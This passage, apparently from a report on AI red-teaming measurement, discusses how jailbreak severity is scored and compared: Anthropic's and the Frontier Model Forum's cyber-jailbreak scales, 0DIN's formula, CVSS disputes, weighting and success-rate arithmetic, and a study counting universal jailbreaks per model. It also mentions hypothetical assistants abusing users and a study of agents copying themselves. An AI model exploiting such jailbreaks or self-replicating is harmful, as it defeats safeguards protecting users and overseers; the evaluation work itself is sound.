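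The first of these reasons makes up for a weakness of adding scores. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes, while another scores 1 for capability gain and a total of 3 on the other axes. Both add up to 4, so a rater who used only the sum would treat them as equally severe, even though the first gives attackers expert-level help and the second barely helps them.

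The rule against lowering a level prevents a developer from calculating a high rating and then arguing it down. But it applies only at the end, and most of the judgement comes earlier, when someone scores the axes. A developer that wanted a low rating could try to justify a 0 for capability gain at the start instead. The draft is also unclear on whether anyone may raise a rating that stopped at 0. That could matter for a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing on its own but removes one obstacle for another jailbreak.

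The Amazon report shows how a small disagreement about capability gain can produce a large disagreement about severity. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the capability gain was 0 or close to it. A score of 0 would make the jailbreak CJS‑0 regardless of the other axes, but a rater who gave it a 1 would have to score those axes too. If the technique involved fairly ordinary questions, as Moussouris's description suggests, it would probably score high on ease of weaponization and perhaps on discoverability, and the total would be well above 1.

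Raters can also score some of the axes inconsistently. If a red teamer discovers a technique in an afternoon and reports it only privately, one rater could give it 0 for discoverability because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, while another could give it the maximum because anyone could find it. Unreliable jailbreaks may also lose points twice. The capability gain is lower if many of the outputs are wrong and an expert has to pick out the good ones, and the technique is harder to weaponize if it needs many retries. These are different problems, but the same jailbreak will often have both.

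### The moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021 and affected very widely used logging software. It imagines a jailbroken model finding the vulnerability at different times. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have given attackers something new and dangerous and gets a severe rating. Today Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it. A jailbreak that finds it now has a capability gain of 0, so the scoring stops there and the rating is CJS‑0.

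The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the *baseline*, which is what attackers can do without the jailbreak, has changed. Similarly, a jailbreak that extracts the ending of the bookshop's orchard novel would provide no capability gain once a newspaper had printed that ending.

A good argument for measuring severity this way is that when a model refuses to find flaws that any scanner can find, it hinders defenders who want to fix them without holding back attackers. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its classifiers. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and is less concerned about those they can. Moussouris made a similar point when she said that all AI models need to be able to help defenders.

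But a moving baseline makes ratings from different dates hard to compare. If a developer had ten jailbreaks rated high last year and two this year, its safeguards might have improved, or other companies' models might have caught up. A rating should therefore come with its date and a list of the tools and models in the baseline. An old rating may also need revising, usually downwards, since attackers' tools tend to improve.

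A more serious problem arises when several models have the same weakness. Suppose five developers each sell a model that will write a certain kind of attack if jailbroken. Each developer can truthfully say that its own jailbreak adds nothing, because an attacker could use one of the other four models. All five jailbreaks would score 0, even though attackers would be unable to get the attack if all five developers fixed their models. Evaluators could avoid this by including another model in the baseline only if it performs the task without being jailbroken. Anthropic's draft lists scanners and other publicly deployed resources as possible parts of the baseline, but doesn't distinguish between models that need to be jailbroken and models that don't.

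The choice of demonstration can also distort the rating. A responsible red teamer may demonstrate a jailbreak by having the model find an old, repaired vulnerability, because finding a new one would create a real danger. A rating based only on that demonstration would show no capability gain, even though the jailbreak might find unknown vulnerabilities just as easily. A developer could check this by trying the jailbreak on newly written test programs with planted flaws of increasing difficulty and comparing the results with how baseline models do on the same programs. This test would also have addressed the officials' apparent worry about Fable 5 more directly than a comparison based only on the flaws Amazon found.

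### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Like Anthropic's draft, the framework is for cyber jailbreaks, and it keeps the draft's overall design but changes the scoring. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is accepting public comments until 21 December. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use for ordinary software flaws.

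| | Anthropic's draft, July | Forum's version 1.0, November |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Capability gain and breadth | Capability gain and capability scope, grouped as severity |
| How easily it leads to harm | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Ease of deployment and ease of discovery, grouped as likelihood |
| Scores | Up to 4 for capability gain | 0 to 3 for each component |
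| Role of capability gain | A 0 ends the scoring; otherwise it is one part of the sum | It limits how low and how high the rating can go |
| Baseline | Moves as tools improve | Moves as tools improve |

Separating severity from likelihood is useful because they change for different reasons. If someone posts a confidential jailbreak on a public forum, attackers become much more likely to use it, but each successful use does no more damage than before. A reader who sees only a combined rating can't tell whether it rose because the jailbreak became more powerful or because it leaked.

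The Forum uses capability gain to set a floor and a ceiling on each rating, which addresses the problem with sums more thoroughly than Anthropic's draft does. If the Forum added its four scores instead, a jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 and a 3 on everything else would get 10 out of 12, while one with a capability gain of 3 and a 0 on everything else would get only 3. A popular jailbreak of little use would then rank far above a rare one that could help an expert cause a disaster. The floor and ceiling prevent the other components from pushing ratings that far in the wrong direction.

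The disadvantage is that a mistake about capability gain now matters more, and people are most likely to dispute that component, as they did over Fable 5. A ceiling may also understate the danger of a jailbreak that helps each attacker only slightly but can be used by thousands of people. Whether that is worse than one that greatly helps three experts depends on the attack, so a general rule can't settle it.

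The boundary between capability gain and scope may also need more work. Kumari's summary describes scope as how broad or powerful the unlocked capability is, so raters who take that literally will score a very powerful but narrow capability highly on both components. Anthropic's draft keeps the two further apart because it measures breadth by how many targets or tasks the technique works on.

Whatever the formula, both schemes would be more informative if raters published the separate scores. Four scores from 0 to 3 can add up to 6 in 44 different ways, and jailbreaks with that same total can call for quite different responses.

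### Scoring how widely a jailbreak works

0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of weaknesses in AI models, uses a score that rates something else. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives it in the form of a worked example, which amounts to this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and M is the share of tested models it affects. R is *retargetability*, the share of test subjects to which an attacker can adapt the technique. F is *fidelity*, roughly how fully the replies deliver what the attacker wanted. Each runs from 0 to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 10.

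In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models. It works on two of three subjects with an average fidelity of 80%. The terms in the brackets are 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24. They add up to 0.695, so the jailbreak scores 6.95.

None of the four terms in the score measures how bad the content is, although 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes the score as reflecting severity, flexibility and real-world impact. The example jailbreak would score 6.95 whichever two of the three subjects it worked on, even if one was a minor nuisance and another could kill people. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* announces seven new scoring attributes for harm categories that 0DIN had been missing. These should make its tests more complete, but a dangerous category would affect the total more than a trivial one only if the formula gave it more weight.

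The score also depends heavily on how many vendors are affected. Suppose a jailbreak works on only one of the ten models, from one of the five vendors, but reaches every subject with perfect fidelity. It scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.30 + 0.30) = 6.65, slightly less than 0DIN's example. If the affected model were far more capable than the other nine, this jailbreak could easily be the worse of the two.

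If other models are also vulnerable, that can therefore push a 0DIN score and a CJS rating in opposite directions. 0DIN gives a higher score to a technique that works on many vendors' models. Under Anthropic's draft, the same technique may rate lower on capability gain, because attackers may be able to get the capability elsewhere. Both approaches suit their purposes. 0DIN has to prioritize hundreds of submissions a month, and a technique that affects many companies means more people to warn, while Anthropic wants to know how urgently to repair its own model. If a red team reports a "severity score" without naming the scale, readers can't tell which approach it follows.

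### Who should do the rating

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises the objection that companies shouldn't own the scale for rating failures of their own products. Some software vendors run their own vulnerability scoring systems, and the same objection would apply to them. It also applies to the Frontier Model Forum's framework. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which make up much of the industry whose models the framework will rate.

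Several competing companies may be less biased than one, since each wants its rivals' jailbreaks rated properly. Amazon's report shows that a member will sometimes warn the government about another. But the members also share an interest in a scale that produces low ratings overall, because high ones could lead to more government intervention.

Resilient Cyber would prefer the work to merge with that of a broader organisation, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author is a founding member of that project, and so has a stake in this recommendation. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also from government agencies, universities and a bank.

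Moving the scale to another organisation wouldn't settle who applies it. A developer has the best access to the model and the logs, so it will probably always do the first rating. A sensible check would be to have an outsider score each serious finding from the same evidence before seeing the developer's scores. If the two scores differ by more than one level, the developer could publish both with the reasons.

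Resilient Cyber's other concern comes from experience with CVSS, which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. For years the US government used these scores to set deadlines for repairs. But a CVSS base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. It also reports that a US federal directive has replaced the CVSS-based deadlines with a decision process that considers more context.

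Jailbreak ratings could go wrong in the same way. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in a model that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. Kumari reports that Microsoft similarly thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone.

A developer can't fully solve this before release, because it doesn't know everywhere its customers will use the model. It can rate the jailbreak as if the model had the most dangerous tools it supports, and leave each customer to adjust the rating for its own system. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't do this, since most didn't adjust their CVSS scores. The developer could at least record whether anyone is already using the jailbreak to do harm, since discoverability and ease of use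 only help predict whether someone will.

### Harms with no attacker

Cyber jailbreaks now have two detailed severity schemes, while most of the harms in the early datasets have nothing comparable. The extra detail doesn't mean that cyberattacks are the worst harm. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that Anthropic has an open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks but a tightly restricted programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. The events of June gave Anthropic a strong reason to work on cyber first.

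Anthropic's scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, but a team that wanted one scale for all its findings could easily make the mistake of using it for other harms. Suppose the bookshop's assistant tells a grieving customer that nobody will miss her. This gives no attacker any new ability, so the capability gain is 0, and a rater who followed Anthropic's steps would stop at "informational", which is far too low.

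Rating severity by capability gain assumes that an attacker wants something and that the victim is someone else. When a model abuses a user or encourages self-harm, the user may be the victim. The harm to her is no smaller because equally cruel remarks exist elsewhere on the internet, so subtracting a baseline makes little sense. The baseline matters a little more when a user asks for self-harm instructions, but a reply that urges her on can do harm even if every fact in it is in a library book.

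The usual alternative is to label the content itself. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* describes a ranking, discontinued in January 2025, that tested models on 1,000 prompts and divided harmful replies into high and low harm. Only high-harm replies counted towards the ranking. This stops many trivial failures from hiding a few grave ones, but it can also hide the trivial ones completely. A model with one high-harm reply would have ranked below a model with 200 low-harm replies and no high-harm ones.

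*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a dataset for training safer models, labels about 265,000 question-answer pairs using three severity levels (minor, moderate and severe) and 19 harm categories. Because the label describes the question and answer together, a refusal of a terrible request can count as safe. Rating severity separately from category lets a team treat a leaked first name as less severe than the leaked address of someone in hiding, though both are privacy failures.

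But the same criteria may not suit every category. *SceneJailEval* (2025), a method for judging jailbreaks, criticizes some existing judges for scoring every reply for truthfulness, which is irrelevant to hate speech. It therefore sorts attempts into 14 scenarios and uses different criteria for each. Accuracy makes bomb-making instructions much more harmful, because wrong instructions are less useful to an attacker, whereas medical advice is dangerous when it is inaccurate.

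People also disagree about which content is worse. *Understanding International Perceptions of the Severity of Harmful Content Online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries and found that severity rankings differed significantly between countries. In all eight, perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, which fits Anthropic's decision to make each level several times more serious than the last. The survey was about social media, so the rankings may not carry over exactly to chatbots, where the abuse comes from a product the user chose to consult.

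A developer with users in many countries therefore can't assume that one group of raters has found the correct order. It seems better to record the ratings by country than to average them, and to base the decision on ratings from the countries where users will see the reply. If raters in one country call a reply severe and those in another call it minor, an average of "moderate" describes neither group's view, and the developer may release a product that seriously offends many of its users. The low agreement between raters in the early datasets is a reason to have several people in each country rate each finding, so that one person's view isn't taken as the whole country's.

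Bias is even harder to rate because it may show only in a comparison between groups, as in Perez and colleagues' test of the Gopher chatbot. A rater would need to see the whole comparison and consider how large the difference is, how many people it affects and what decisions depend on it.

Red teams probably need at least two kinds of rating. They can rate failures that help an attacker by how much the reply adds to what the attacker could already do as of a stated date. They can rate failures that hurt the user or a third party directly by how much harm the reply could do, to whom, and whether anyone could undo it. Some findings need both ratings, such as a reply that reveals a private address to a stalker.

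The two teams' ratings of assistants A and B also have to be consistent. If A's team rates a crude insult as moderate and B's team rates the same insult as minor, A will look worse than B for the same failure. The simplest way to prevent this is to have the same people rate all 21 distinct failures in a random order, without knowing which assistant produced each one.

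## Combining severity ratings into a total

Suppose one group of people has now rated all 21 distinct failures without knowing which assistant produced them.

| | Low | Medium | High | Critical | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Assistant B | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Assistant A has more failures, but assistant B has the only critical one. Which assistant is worse overall depends on how much a critical failure matters compared with a low-severity one, and the ratings don't contain that information.

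### Why band numbers can't simply be added

Severity bands form an *ordinal* scale, which ranks things without measuring the distances between them. A runner in second place, for example, may have finished a tenth of a second or a minute after the winner. A *cardinal* scale, such as weight in kilograms, measures amounts, so its values can be added.

Numbering the severity bands from 1 to 4 ranks them but doesn't measure how much worse one band is than another. If A has ten harms in band 1 and two in band 2, its total is 10 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 14. If B has six in band 1, two in band 2 and one in band 4, its total is also 14 (6 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 4). Numbering the bands 1, 2, 3 and 40 would keep them in the same order, but B's total would rise to 50 while A's stayed at 14.

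Averages have the same problem, and they can also fall when a team finds more failures. With the numbers 1 to 4, B's average is 1.56 per failure. If B's team found ten more low failures, the average would fall to 1.26 and B would look better.

A meaningful total needs severity weights:

total = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + w₄n₄

where n₁ to n₄ are the numbers of failures in each band and w₁ to w₄ are the weights. Each set of weights is a claim about how many minor failures are as bad as one grave one. The weights 1 to 4 imply that four mildly rude replies are as bad as one set of working weapon instructions, which few people would accept if somebody put it to them that way.

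### How much the weights matter

With weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, A totals 30 and B totals 1,026. Other ratios between neighbouring bands give totals in between.

| Each band counts as | Weights | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the last | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 14 | 18 |
| 3 times | 1, 3, 9, 27 | 16 | 39 |
| 5 times | 1, 5, 25, 125 | 20 | 141 |
| 10 times | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 30 | 1,026 |

B is worse in every row. Each assistant has two medium failures, which cancel out, so only B's one critical failure and A's four extra low ones affect which total is higher. B's total is higher whenever a critical failure counts for more than four low ones, and the weights 1 to 4 produce a tie because they count a critical failure as exactly four low ones. Anthropic gives no number for the "several times" between levels of its jailbreak scale, but B would be worse on any reasonable reading.

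B's total is 1.3 times A's in the first row and 34 times A's in the last, so a headline saying that B is 34 times as unsafe would mostly reflect the choice of weights.

Even the steepest weights make a thousand low-severity failures equal to one critical failure. An assistant with 1,027 low-severity failures and nothing worse would score higher than B. An automated attacker could plausibly find that many if the team merged only identical texts. Larger weights would raise the number needed but wouldn't remove the problem.

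In a weighted sum, enough mild harms can count for as much as one severe harm. Whether this is a mistake is partly an ethical question. Some people think that small harms to many people can add up to something as bad as a great harm to one, while others think that no number of mild insults is as bad as a death.

A weighted total also assumes that failures don't make each other worse. One failure that reveals where someone lives and another that helps a stalker avoid detection may be far more dangerous together. Anthropic's draft lets raters raise a jailbreak's level for this reason, but a weighted total would leave out the added danger unless the team recorded the combination as a separate failure.

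### The dispute over CVSS arithmetic

Security researchers have had a similar argument about CVSS, the 0-to-10 score for software flaws. A rater answers questions about a flaw by choosing from ordered options, and an equation turns the answers into a score. For example, if an attacker can exploit the flaw only from an adjacent network, the equation uses 0.62 for that answer.

Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University criticised this arithmetic in 2018. Spring also co-wrote a report for NIST, the US standards institute, that summarises the objection (NIST, 2022). According to the report, the CVSS specification doesn't justify turning ordered options into numbers, the particular numbers it uses, or the equation that combines them. The critics compare this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6".

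Manion (2017), who had himself contributed to CVSS, made a related complaint in *Desperately Seeking Severity*. He said that experts rank flaws by severity and then "create math to fit". One of his examples is Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read secrets from web servers' memory. Its base score was 5.0 under version 2 of CVSS and 7.5 under version 3.

NIST agrees that such arithmetic is "invalid in most cases" but defends using the scores to rank flaws. It argues that if the equation ranks flaws as experts would, it doesn't matter that nobody can explain it. To test this, 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS compared 66 combinations of answers. NIST then constructed scores that fully agreed with the experts' combined judgement and were as close as possible to the CVSS scores. The two sets of scores differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, and 65 of the 66 combinations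 fell in the right severity band. The test didn't cover the other 2,430 combinations, and it shows only that the equation matches the opinions of the people who maintain it.

Ranking flaws by CVSS score is defensible, but that doesn't justify adding the scores up. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), which is not a red-team study, weights flaws by CVSS score and by the number of models affected. It reports that 11 of 17 kinds of flaw account for about 80% of the weighted total. It gives 9.3 to a flaw that lets attackers send requests through someone else's server, and 4.8 to dead code, which does nothing useful. Two kinds of flaw scoring 4.8 would therefore together outweigh one scoring 9.3 if each affected the same number of models. The paper says that CVSS scores should only be a starting point.

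Other defenders of CVSS blame its users. In the mailing-list discussion *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, Bruce (2019) writes that the trouble comes from treating the score as an organisation's whole risk when it is only one part. He worked on Intel's security response team but was giving his own opinion. Smelkovs (2019) adds in the same discussion that CVSS has let the industry separate emergencies from problems that can wait for the next routine update. Both points seem right, but neither requires adding scores into a total, since the work they describe is done one flaw at a time.

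### Summaries that need only the order

The simplest alternative is to publish the counts by band, as in the table at the start of this section. This lets readers apply their own weights, and sometimes it settles the comparison without any. The trick is to count from the top down:

| Failures rated | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | 1 |
| High or worse | 0 | 1 |
| Medium or worse | 2 | 3 |
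| Low or worse | 12 | 9 |

An assistant with the higher count in every row would have the higher total under any weights that increase with severity. B has the higher count in the first three rows but not the last, so someone who gave nearly equal weight to every failure could still consider A worse. The disadvantage of a table is that it doesn't always show which assistant is worse, and a reader in a hurry may look only at the bottom row.

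Reporting only the worst finding gives a clear result, medium for A and critical for B. It suits release decisions where one critical failure is enough to stop the release. But it's a poor measure of progress, because the result wouldn't change if a developer fixed 49 of 50 critical failures.

Another option is to rank by the highest band first. The assistant with more critical failures is worse, and the lower bands matter only if there is a tie. B is therefore worse than A. This uses all the bands without having to decide how far apart they are, but it would rank an assistant with one critical failure as worse than an assistant with 500 high failures and no critical ones.

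*SkillDRE* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming method for the skills that AI agents use, turns this ranking into a weighted total. It gives high, medium and low findings weights of 10,000, 1,000 and 10, and prefers the candidate with the lowest total. The weights are far enough apart that, if the counts stay small, no reduction in lower-severity findings can make up for an extra high one. They aren't meant to imply that a high finding is exactly ten times as bad as a medium one. The limits are nine medium and 99 low findings, because a tenth medium finding would bring the medium total to 10,000, the same as one high finding. A team that used these weights for a much longer log would lose the guarantee.

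### Expected harm

None of these summaries considers how often a failure will happen once people use the assistant. *Expected harm* does:

expected harm = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

where cᵢ is the chance that failure i occurs in a conversation and dᵢ is the damage it does when it occurs. If B's critical failure happens once in a million conversations and does a thousand times as much damage as a low failure, it contributes as much expected harm as a low failure that happens once in a thousand.

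Expected harm is the summary closest to what a developer ultimately cares about, but it is also the hardest to calculate. How often a failure will occur in ordinary use can't be estimated from a red team's log, because red teamers try to cause failures and most users don't. The estimated probability of a rare, disastrous failure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would make its expected harm wrong by the same factor. The damage also has to be in a common unit, so the problem of choosing weights remains.

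Organisations often avoid estimating these numbers by using a *risk matrix*, a table that converts frequency and severity ratings into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed such tables mathematically and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples of this, which involves two fuel-leak hazards and a US military standard.

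Risk matrices do worst when severe events tend to be rare. Cox calls them "worse than useless" in some such cases because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. In an invented example, each failure's chance (in percent) and damage (from 0 to 100) add up to 75. A matrix splits both scales at 50 and rates a failure medium if either number is above 50, and low if neither is. Every failure it rates medium then has a lower expected damage (chance times damage) than every failure it rates low.

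| Failure | Chance | Damage | Matrix rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 35 | Low | 14 |
| Y | 10% | 65 | Medium | 6.5 |

The matrix ranks Y above X, though X has more than twice the expected harm. In this set, every failure rated low has an expected harm of at least 12.5 and every failure rated medium has less, so a developer would set better priorities by choosing at random than by following the matrix.

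Red-team findings may well follow this pattern, because developers usually put their strongest safeguards around the most dangerous requests, which should make severe failures rarer than mild ones. A team with rough estimates of probability and damage should therefore multiply them directly instead of first converting them to bands.

### Decisions instead of scores

Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, propose dropping the scores. Their method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), starts from the idea that "decisions are not numbers". An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw and follows a decision tree to one of four outcomes: defer, fix on the usual schedule, fix sooner than usual, or fix immediately. Companies that write software and organisations that install it use different trees because they make different decisions.

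In Spring and colleagues' worked example, a hospital learns of a flaw in its patients' insulin pumps. Nobody appears to have exploited it yet, and an attacker would need to be near the patient, but the attack looks straightforward and a wrong dose could kill within hours. Under their decision tree, the hospital should fix the flaw sooner than usual. If three flaws get the same priority, the hospital can fix them in any order. Spring and colleagues consider such ties more honest than CVSS scores, which are off by 1.5 to 2.5 points in practice, so the difference between 4.5 and 4.6 is meaningless.

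A red team could use a similar tree with outcomes such as stopping the release, fixing the failure before release, fixing it in the next round of training, or only recording it. The most useful line in the report for B might then be that one failure stops the release.

However, decision trees still require judgement, because someone has to decide which combinations of answers lead to which outcome. That involves the same trade-offs as choosing weights. In a pilot of an earlier version, six analysts agreed so little about one of the questions that Spring and colleagues removed it. They also describe their recommendations as hypotheses that need testing. They doubt that there is always a reliable way to combine the ratings of several flaws into one, so we can't use SSVC to determine whether A or B is worse overall.

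### Weighted scores in recent red-team studies

*SkillDRE* is unusual in publishing weights for adding up findings by severity band. Several other recent papers use severity weights for something else.

Some scoring methods combine several ratings of a single finding. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives severity a weight of 0.4, and breadth, novelty and reproducibility 0.2 each. If all four use the same scale starting at zero, a harmless finding with the maximum score on the other three would outrank a finding with the maximum score only on severity. Novelty is a good reason to investigate a finding but doesn't make it more harmful.

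*CART* (2026) scores each failure with a weighted sum of its severity, blast radius (roughly, how far the damage spreads), reproducibility and the judge's confidence. Each team chooses the weights. With equal weights, a trivial failure can gain priority just because the judge is sure about it. Checking an uncertain finding before rating it would usually make more sense, because this keeps doubt about whether a failure is real separate from how bad it is.

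Other papers combine results across many tests and check whether the weights matter. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) scores the risk that AI agents will copy themselves by combining a measure of frequency with one of severity. It tried weights of 0.3/0.7, 0.4/0.6 and 0.5/0.5, and reports that they hardly affected the ranking of five models. But in one setting, three of the models rank in the same order on both measures, so changing the weights could hardly have reordered them. Such a test is only informative when the measures rank models differently, as the counts of low and critical failures do for A and B.

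*From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) measures how much extra loss an attack on an agent's memory causes, as a weighted average over many queries. It recalculates the average with equal weight for each subject area, then with double weight for queries involving money, outside tools or irreversible actions. For GPT-4o on one benchmark, the paper's own attack scored between 0.55 and 0.61, while the strongest rival attack never scored above 0.03. The paper also multiplies the weights by 1,000 sets of random factors between 0.5 and 2. The new weights didn't depend on the attacks' results, which matters because a team that sees the results first can pick weights that favour its own product.

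The same check on A and B gives different results for the two sets of weights. With weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, B would still be worse if the critical weight fell to 500 and the low weight rose to 2, because B's total would be 500 and A's would be 8. A and B tie when the weights run from 1 to 4, so even a slight change to the weights could make either one worse.

### When one rating is in dispute

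B's result depends heavily on its one critical failure. The table below shows B's totals if the raters move that failure to a lower band. A's totals stay at 14 and 30.

| B's worst failure | B's total, weights 1 to 4 | B's total, weights 1 to 1,000 | Worse by worst finding | Worse by highest band first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 14 | 1,026 | B | B |
| High | 13 | 126 | B | B |
| Medium | 12 | 36 | Tie | B |
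| Low | 11 | 27 | Tie | A |

Moving the failure down one band cuts B's total by almost 90% under the steep weights and by only one point under the flat ones. The flat weights look more stable only because they give so little importance to a critical failure. The two rankings by order don't change unless the raters move the failure down by at least two bands.

If a reviewer decided that one of A's ten low failures was critical, A's total under the steep weights would jump from 30 to 1,029, just above B's. So it makes sense to get a second opinion on low ratings as well as high ones, at least for failures in dangerous subjects.

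Expected harm could change by any amount, depending on how much damage the raters assign to the disputed failure and how often they expect it to occur.

When raters disagree, a team can calculate each summary twice, once with the lowest band any rater gave each failure and once with the highest, and publish both results. If some raters called B's worst failure high and others called it critical, and they agreed on everything else, B's total would range from 126 to 1,026 under the steep weights, against 30 for A. B would be worse than A across the whole range, though how much worse would be very uncertain. With many disputed ratings, using all the lowest or all the highest bands would give an unrealistically wide range. The team could instead pick one rater's band at random for each failure, repeat this a thousand times, and report how often B comes out worse.

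## Adjusting for effort and estimating what was missed

None of the totals for assistants A and B accounts for how long each team searched. A's team spent 100 hours and B's team spent 25, so B may have more failures left to find.

### Findings per hour

The simplest correction is to divide the findings by the effort. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's language models of that name, is an early example. More than 350 people attacked the models, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Meta used what they found to train safer versions, and red teamers then attacked those, over several months. For each exercise, the researchers calculated

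γ = (prompts that drew a violating reply) / (people × hours)

On the model with 7 billion parameters, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. A red teamer who had once found a working prompt every 33 minutes now needed about two and a quarter hours. (The paper calls γ the model's robustness, which is confusing because a robust model has a low γ.)

The model probably did improve, but it's hard to tell how much. If the later red teamers were less experienced, or had used up their best ideas, γ would have fallen anyway. If they had learned from earlier rounds, the fall in γ understates the improvement. Meta also replayed prompts that had worked before, and each new version rejected 90% of them on average. Unlike γ, which measures how hard it was to find more failures, this figure measures how well Meta fixed the ones it already knew about.

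Repeats raise γ because it counts prompts rather than distinct failures. A's rate is 0.12 distinct failures an hour and B's is 0.36, three times as high.

### Hours, attempts, people and money

A team can measure effort in several units, and the choice of unit can lead to very different results. In an invented example, a specialist and a program attack the same model.

| | Specialist | Program |
|---|---|---|
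| Attempts per hour | 5 | 10,000 |
| Cost per hour | $150 | $20 |
| Findings per hour | 1 | 10 |
| Findings per 100 attempts | 20 | 0.1 |
| Cost per finding | $150 | $2 |

The specialist produces 200 times as many findings per attempt, but the program produces ten times as many per hour and 75 times as many per dollar. A developer who replaced specialists with programs between two releases would see findings per attempt fall by 99.5%, even if the model hadn't changed.

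The number of people matters separately from the hours they work. Ten people who each spend an hour will usually try a wider range of ideas than one person who spends ten. But a large headcount can mislead, since a few people may do most of the red teaming, as in Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

Skill can matter more than any of these. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models for FAR.AI, a research non-profit. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and had a program combine them at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. An experienced red teamer then put together another 500. They called a candidate universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

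| | Universal, of 1,000 random candidates | Universal, of 500 expert candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's candidate jailbreaks were 12 times as likely as the random ones to work on Grok, and 26 times as likely to work on Gemini. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini under random search but only 1.7 times as many under expert search, so how much weaker it looks depends on who attacks. Timm and colleagues found that the two searches did well and badly in nearly the same areas, so the expert didn't find a different kind of weakness.

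The rate a red team measures also depends on its access to the model. An attack can act on a model's standing instructions, the earlier turns of a conversation or the output of connected tools, but an ordinary user of a chat app usually controls only her own messages. Someone who downloads a model can also change how it runs. A rate measured with wide access therefore tends to overstate what an ordinary user could achieve.

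### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate already divides by attempts or goals, but that isn't enough to make two rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the *estimate*, which is the rate a team calculates, from the *estimand*, which is the true quantity the team wants to know. They set two conditions for a comparison:

- *Conceptual coherence* means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands.
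- *Measurement validity* means that each rate measures its estimand accurately.

Collecting more data reduces random error, but it can't fix a comparison that fails either condition.

To define an estimand, a team has to state what counts as success, which goals it wants to draw conclusions about and the conditions under which the attacker works. The number of tries is one of those conditions, and researchers often overlook it. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own way of jailbreaking a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older method. The study collected 392 replies to each request for its own method and picked the most promising one, but collected only one reply per request for the older method. If each reply has only a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%, so the comparison doesn't establish which method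 is better.

The same arithmetic matters with far fewer tries. If an attempt succeeds 2% of the time, it fails 98% of the time. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.82, so the chance of at least one success is about 18%. In general, for K independent tries that each succeed with probability p,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

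This formula applies to one goal. A team that knows only the average success rate over many goals can't use it safely, because the rate may differ from goal to goal. Here are three invented sets of 100 goals, all with an average success rate of 2% per try.

| How the goals differ | Success rate, one try | Success rate, ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 2% chance | 2% | 18% |
| 20 goals have a 10% chance, 80 have none | 2% | 13% |
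| 2 goals always succeed, 98 never do | 2% | 2% |

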